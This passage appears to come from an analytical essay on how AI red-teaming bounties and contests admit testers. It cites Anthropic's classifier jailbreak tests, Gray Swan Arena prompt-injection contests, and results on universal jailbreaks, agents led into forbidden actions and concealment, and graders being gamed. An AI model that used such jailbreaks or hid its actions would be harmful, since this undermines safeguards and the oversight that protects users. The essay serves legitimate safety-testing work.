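| Gray Swan Arena | Open | One account per person | Share of $300,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Open | No jailbreaks | Not in the announcement |
| Google AI bounty | Open | Security flaws only | $30,000 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Application | Confidentiality agreement | $50,000 |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty, May 2025 | Invitation, on application | Experience with jailbreaks | $25,000 |

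Even without a fee, applicants to the selective programmes must put a little effort into the form, and a confidentiality agreement can be a much larger burden. Suppose a researcher has a 2% chance of winning the $50,000 reward, which is worth $1,000 on average. She would do better to test a public model on her own if she could then publish a paper on her attempts worth $2,000 to her career. A hobbyist who never meant to publish loses nothing by signing. The agreement therefore deters academics more than hobbyists, regardless of which group is better at finding jailbreaks.

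### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic has used selected entry to test one system and open entry to test a related one. Both systems used classifiers, separate models that read a user's prompts and the main model's answers and block the dangerous ones. In both tests, Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions on a subject.

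*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, which lasted two months. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405, largely based on how a model, Claude 3 Opus, graded their written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Most of those invited had attacked models before, but some were beginners. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

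Participants sent 113 reports. Anthropic set aside 28, mostly because they were not applicable or concerned the wrong subject. None of the others contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a related system for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 13,960 people tried it, and 339 of them got past the first of eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four entrants then did, including a team of two that Anthropic judged to have found a universal jailbreak.

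| | Invited programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| People admitted | 405 | 13,960 |
| Serious participants | 183 | 339 |
| Hours they spent | About 4,720 | About 3,700 |
| Recorded activity | 113 reports | Over 300,000 chats |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

"Serious" means different things in the two columns. In the invited programme it means sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times, while in the demonstration it means passing the first question. The hours in the first column are uncertain (3,242 to 7,417) because Sharma and colleagues calibrated them using testers' own reports of their time.

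The first test and the public demonstration differed in too many ways to show that the public found what the invited testers had missed. The classifiers in the first test would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The public presumably attacked something closer to a later version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The public also faced eight questions about chemical weapons instead of ten questions across four subjects. Software marked their answers immediately and they could keep trying, while invited testers could usually resubmit a report only once. People in the demonstration could also read the paper about the first test.

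The result could also be luck. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, on average once per 3,700 hours of serious work, then a 4,720-hour test has a 28% chance of producing none. One success against zero is very weak evidence about entry rules, even before allowing for the other differences.

The comparison is more informative about effort. The 183 active testers in the invited programme spent about 26 hours each, while the 339 in the demonstration spent 11. The other 13,621 visitors spent roughly half an hour each. The application process may have selected for persistence, but the invited testers also had two months instead of a week.

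Only 45% of the people Anthropic invited became active. The rate was similar in an open contest that HackerOne ran with the training company Hack The Box in 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 of the 504 people who registered, or 43%, were active. Applicants who filled in a form and passed a review seem about as likely to lose interest as people who merely signed up, although the two studies may not define activity in the same way.

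How much Anthropic lost by turning away 395 applicants depends on how capable they were. The 339 people who passed the first question produced one universal jailbreak between them. If the rejected applicants were as capable, Anthropic could expect to have lost about one universal jailbreak. If they were like the average visitor, the chance of losing one was about 3%. Anthropic still selected its testers after that. Its next bounty was by invitation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes testing later classifiers with red-teamers working through HackerOne and with British and American government institutes.

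### Would a fee have kept the best testers?

If a few people make most of the discoveries, a developer might hope to lose little by excluding everyone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from an open Arena contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks by attacking 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Contributions roughly followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for a large part of the total, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

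If successes and prize money had both followed the textbook 80/20 split, the top 93 people would have had about 6,900 successes in total and won an average of $344 each, while the other 371 would have had about 1,700 successes in total and won an average of $22 each. A $100 entry fee would then have been a good filter, provided that everyone knew in advance which group they would be in.

A newcomer with no idea how good they are should expect to win the average prize, which was $86, and so should refuse to pay a $100 fee. The fee would keep established experts but lose every newcomer who reasoned this way, including those who would have been among the best.

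This is a real risk in red teaming, where skilled people can come from unexpected backgrounds. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. Selecting by conventional credentials might also have missed that person. Wang and colleagues found a partly similar pattern at Google, where much of the benefit of higher bounties came from a few very productive newcomers.

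Gray Swan has gone as far as paying people to start. In one contest, Gray Swan gave $100 to each of the first 50 new users who made a model misbehave. This reverses the entry fee and costs at most $5,000, and since it rewards only success, it gives nobody a reason to sign up and do nothing. (It does give people a reason to open second accounts, which the Arena forbids.)

An easy first task lets people find out with less effort whether they have any talent. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, about 98% of active players solved the introductory challenge but only 34% solved the last one. A developer can let everyone try the early levels and then invite the people who get furthest to do more sensitive work. Gray Swan now offers its top performers this route, which is similar to GitHub's invitation tier for proven bug hunters.

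Charging for each attempt would be worse than charging for entry. Contestants made about 31 attempts for every success, so a fee of 10 cents per attempt would have cost them $3.14 per success, when the prize money came to only $4.63 per success. The most persistent testers would have paid the most, even though a developer running a contest wants persistence.

A charge per attempt would also push people towards weaker models. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. At 10 cents an attempt, a success would cost an average of $20 against the first and about $1.20 against the second. The developer with the stronger safeguards most needs skilled people to keep trying, but it would get fewer of them unless it offered much larger prizes.

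The pool of people able and willing to attack the leading models has also shrunk, according to Fredrikson, because they now have to attack agents in complicated simulated environments instead of just talking to a chatbot. The Arena's online community, about 15,000 people at its height, has not shrunk, but he thought it would have without a lot of work by the company. An organiser that has to work to keep its volunteers has little to gain from charging them a fee.

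### Failed attacks cost little to score

Open entry is practical in red teaming because software can often check whether an attack worked. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, most of the 41 scenarios used two automatic judges. One checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, such as marking an important email as read. The other, a language model, scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid what had happened, and a score above 7 counted as a pass.

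Participants could try an attack privately before asking for a verdict, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Of these 67,634 submissions, 12.8% succeeded, which is lower than the 15 or 16% of reports that curl confirmed in spring 2026. If a person had needed four hours to rule out each failure, reviewing them would have taken about 236,000 hours, whereas if an automatic verdict costs 5 cents, judging every submission would have cost less than $3,400.

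*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an even larger contest with a similar success rate, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The contest didn't require anyone to read all 1.8 million conversations, which would have been infeasible.

Failed attacks have some value in AI red teaming because they help measure how often a model resists, whereas a rejected bug report is usually waste. The measurement depends on who is attacking, though. Suppose experts succeed in 6% of attempts and beginners in 1%, and each group makes half the attempts, so the overall success rate is 3.5%. A fee that drove out the beginners would raise it to 6%, and the model would look less safe although it hadn't changed. Success rates from an open contest and an invited programme therefore can't be compared directly.

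Automatic scoring has its own weaknesses. During Anthropic's public demonstration, the grading software refused to judge about 1% of submissions, although Anthropic later calculated that a better grader would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. The invited programme had a more serious problem. Its highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grader by obtaining text that matched the marking scheme but was little use to someone who wanted to cause harm. Sharma and colleagues concluded that evaluation had been the weakest part of the system.

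People therefore still have to check the attacks that matter most. After the demonstration, Anthropic had a manageable number of difficult cases to judge, four out of 13,960 entrants. It decided that one of these finalists had found a universal jailbreak, called another borderline and ruled out two.

Software also detects new ideas less reliably than it detects successes. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of earlier attacks, but this would miss a copy with one word changed. They also found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so many of the 8,648 successes were probably variations on the same few ideas. When they turned the results into a test for future models, they kept at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679.

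A developer learns much less from the hundredth variation on an attack than from the first, so a contest that pays by the number of successes may mostly receive repeated attacks. In the contest with the newcomers' prizes, Gray Swan also paid for examples of models refusing harmless requests, and required each person's examples to be meaningfully different from one another. Such a rule is harder to apply across entrants, because they can't see each other's submissions.

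Weaker participants can also add useful variety. In the 80/20 example, the bottom 371 people had only a fifth of the successes, but if each had a 1% chance of finding a kind of attack that no expert had thought of, there was a 98% chance that at least one would. Gray Swan's sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, claims that people from different cultures and languages find attacks that an internal team wouldn't. It offers no comparison, but the argument is plausible, and an entry cost would risk losing those attacks to save a few cents of scoring.

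### Open reporting on dangerous subjects

Contests produce reports only on what the organisers decided to test. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for much wider reporting. It calls on AI developers to run broad disclosure programmes, use standard report forms and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. It also proposes a system for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects, since different companies' models often share weaknesses.

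Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies in the contest data that worked on models from several developers, which supports this last point. If one company receives such an attack under a confidentiality agreement and tells nobody, the others remain exposed. The American standards agency NIST says that real attackers keep adapting to each defence, and that competitions among human red-teamers better measure how well defences will hold up against them.

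Vetting is most justified when a successful attack would itself be dangerous. A universal jailbreak for biology questions could help someone make a weapon, and a tester who finds one can publish or sell it. Vetting also makes sense when testers get access that the public doesn't have. Gray Swan's public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on, but some of its private contests use models without them. Those contests admit only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements.

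Vetting protects much less when the model is already on sale, because someone who wants dangerous information can attack the public product without applying to any programme. Rejecting that person's application only denies them access to unreleased systems, the developer's feedback and the reward.

Written applications have also become a less reliable way to vet people, because a chatbot can write thoughtful answers about ethics as easily as it writes job proposals. Past work and references are harder to fake, but relying on them would favour people who are already known and might have kept out the Melbourne lawyer.

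A developer can often make the test safer instead of restricting who takes it. In the invited programme, Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be hazardous. This allows more people to take part, but a jailbreak that works on safe questions may also work on dangerous ones, so the developer still has to handle the results carefully.

A red-teaming project can accept attacks from anyone and still restrict who reads them. Dziemian and colleagues accepted attacks from anyone who registered, then gave each developer the data on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against Qwen, an openly available model, and none of the 95 worked on the commercial models. Other researchers can't see most of the data, but contributors didn't have to pay or pass an interview.

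Some people will also come across a dangerous jailbreak by accident, and it would be a mistake to make them apply, wait and sign an agreement before reporting it. Anthropic has an email address where they can report jailbreaks without these steps. In 2025 the company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public forums, which may alert it to attacks by people who would never have applied.
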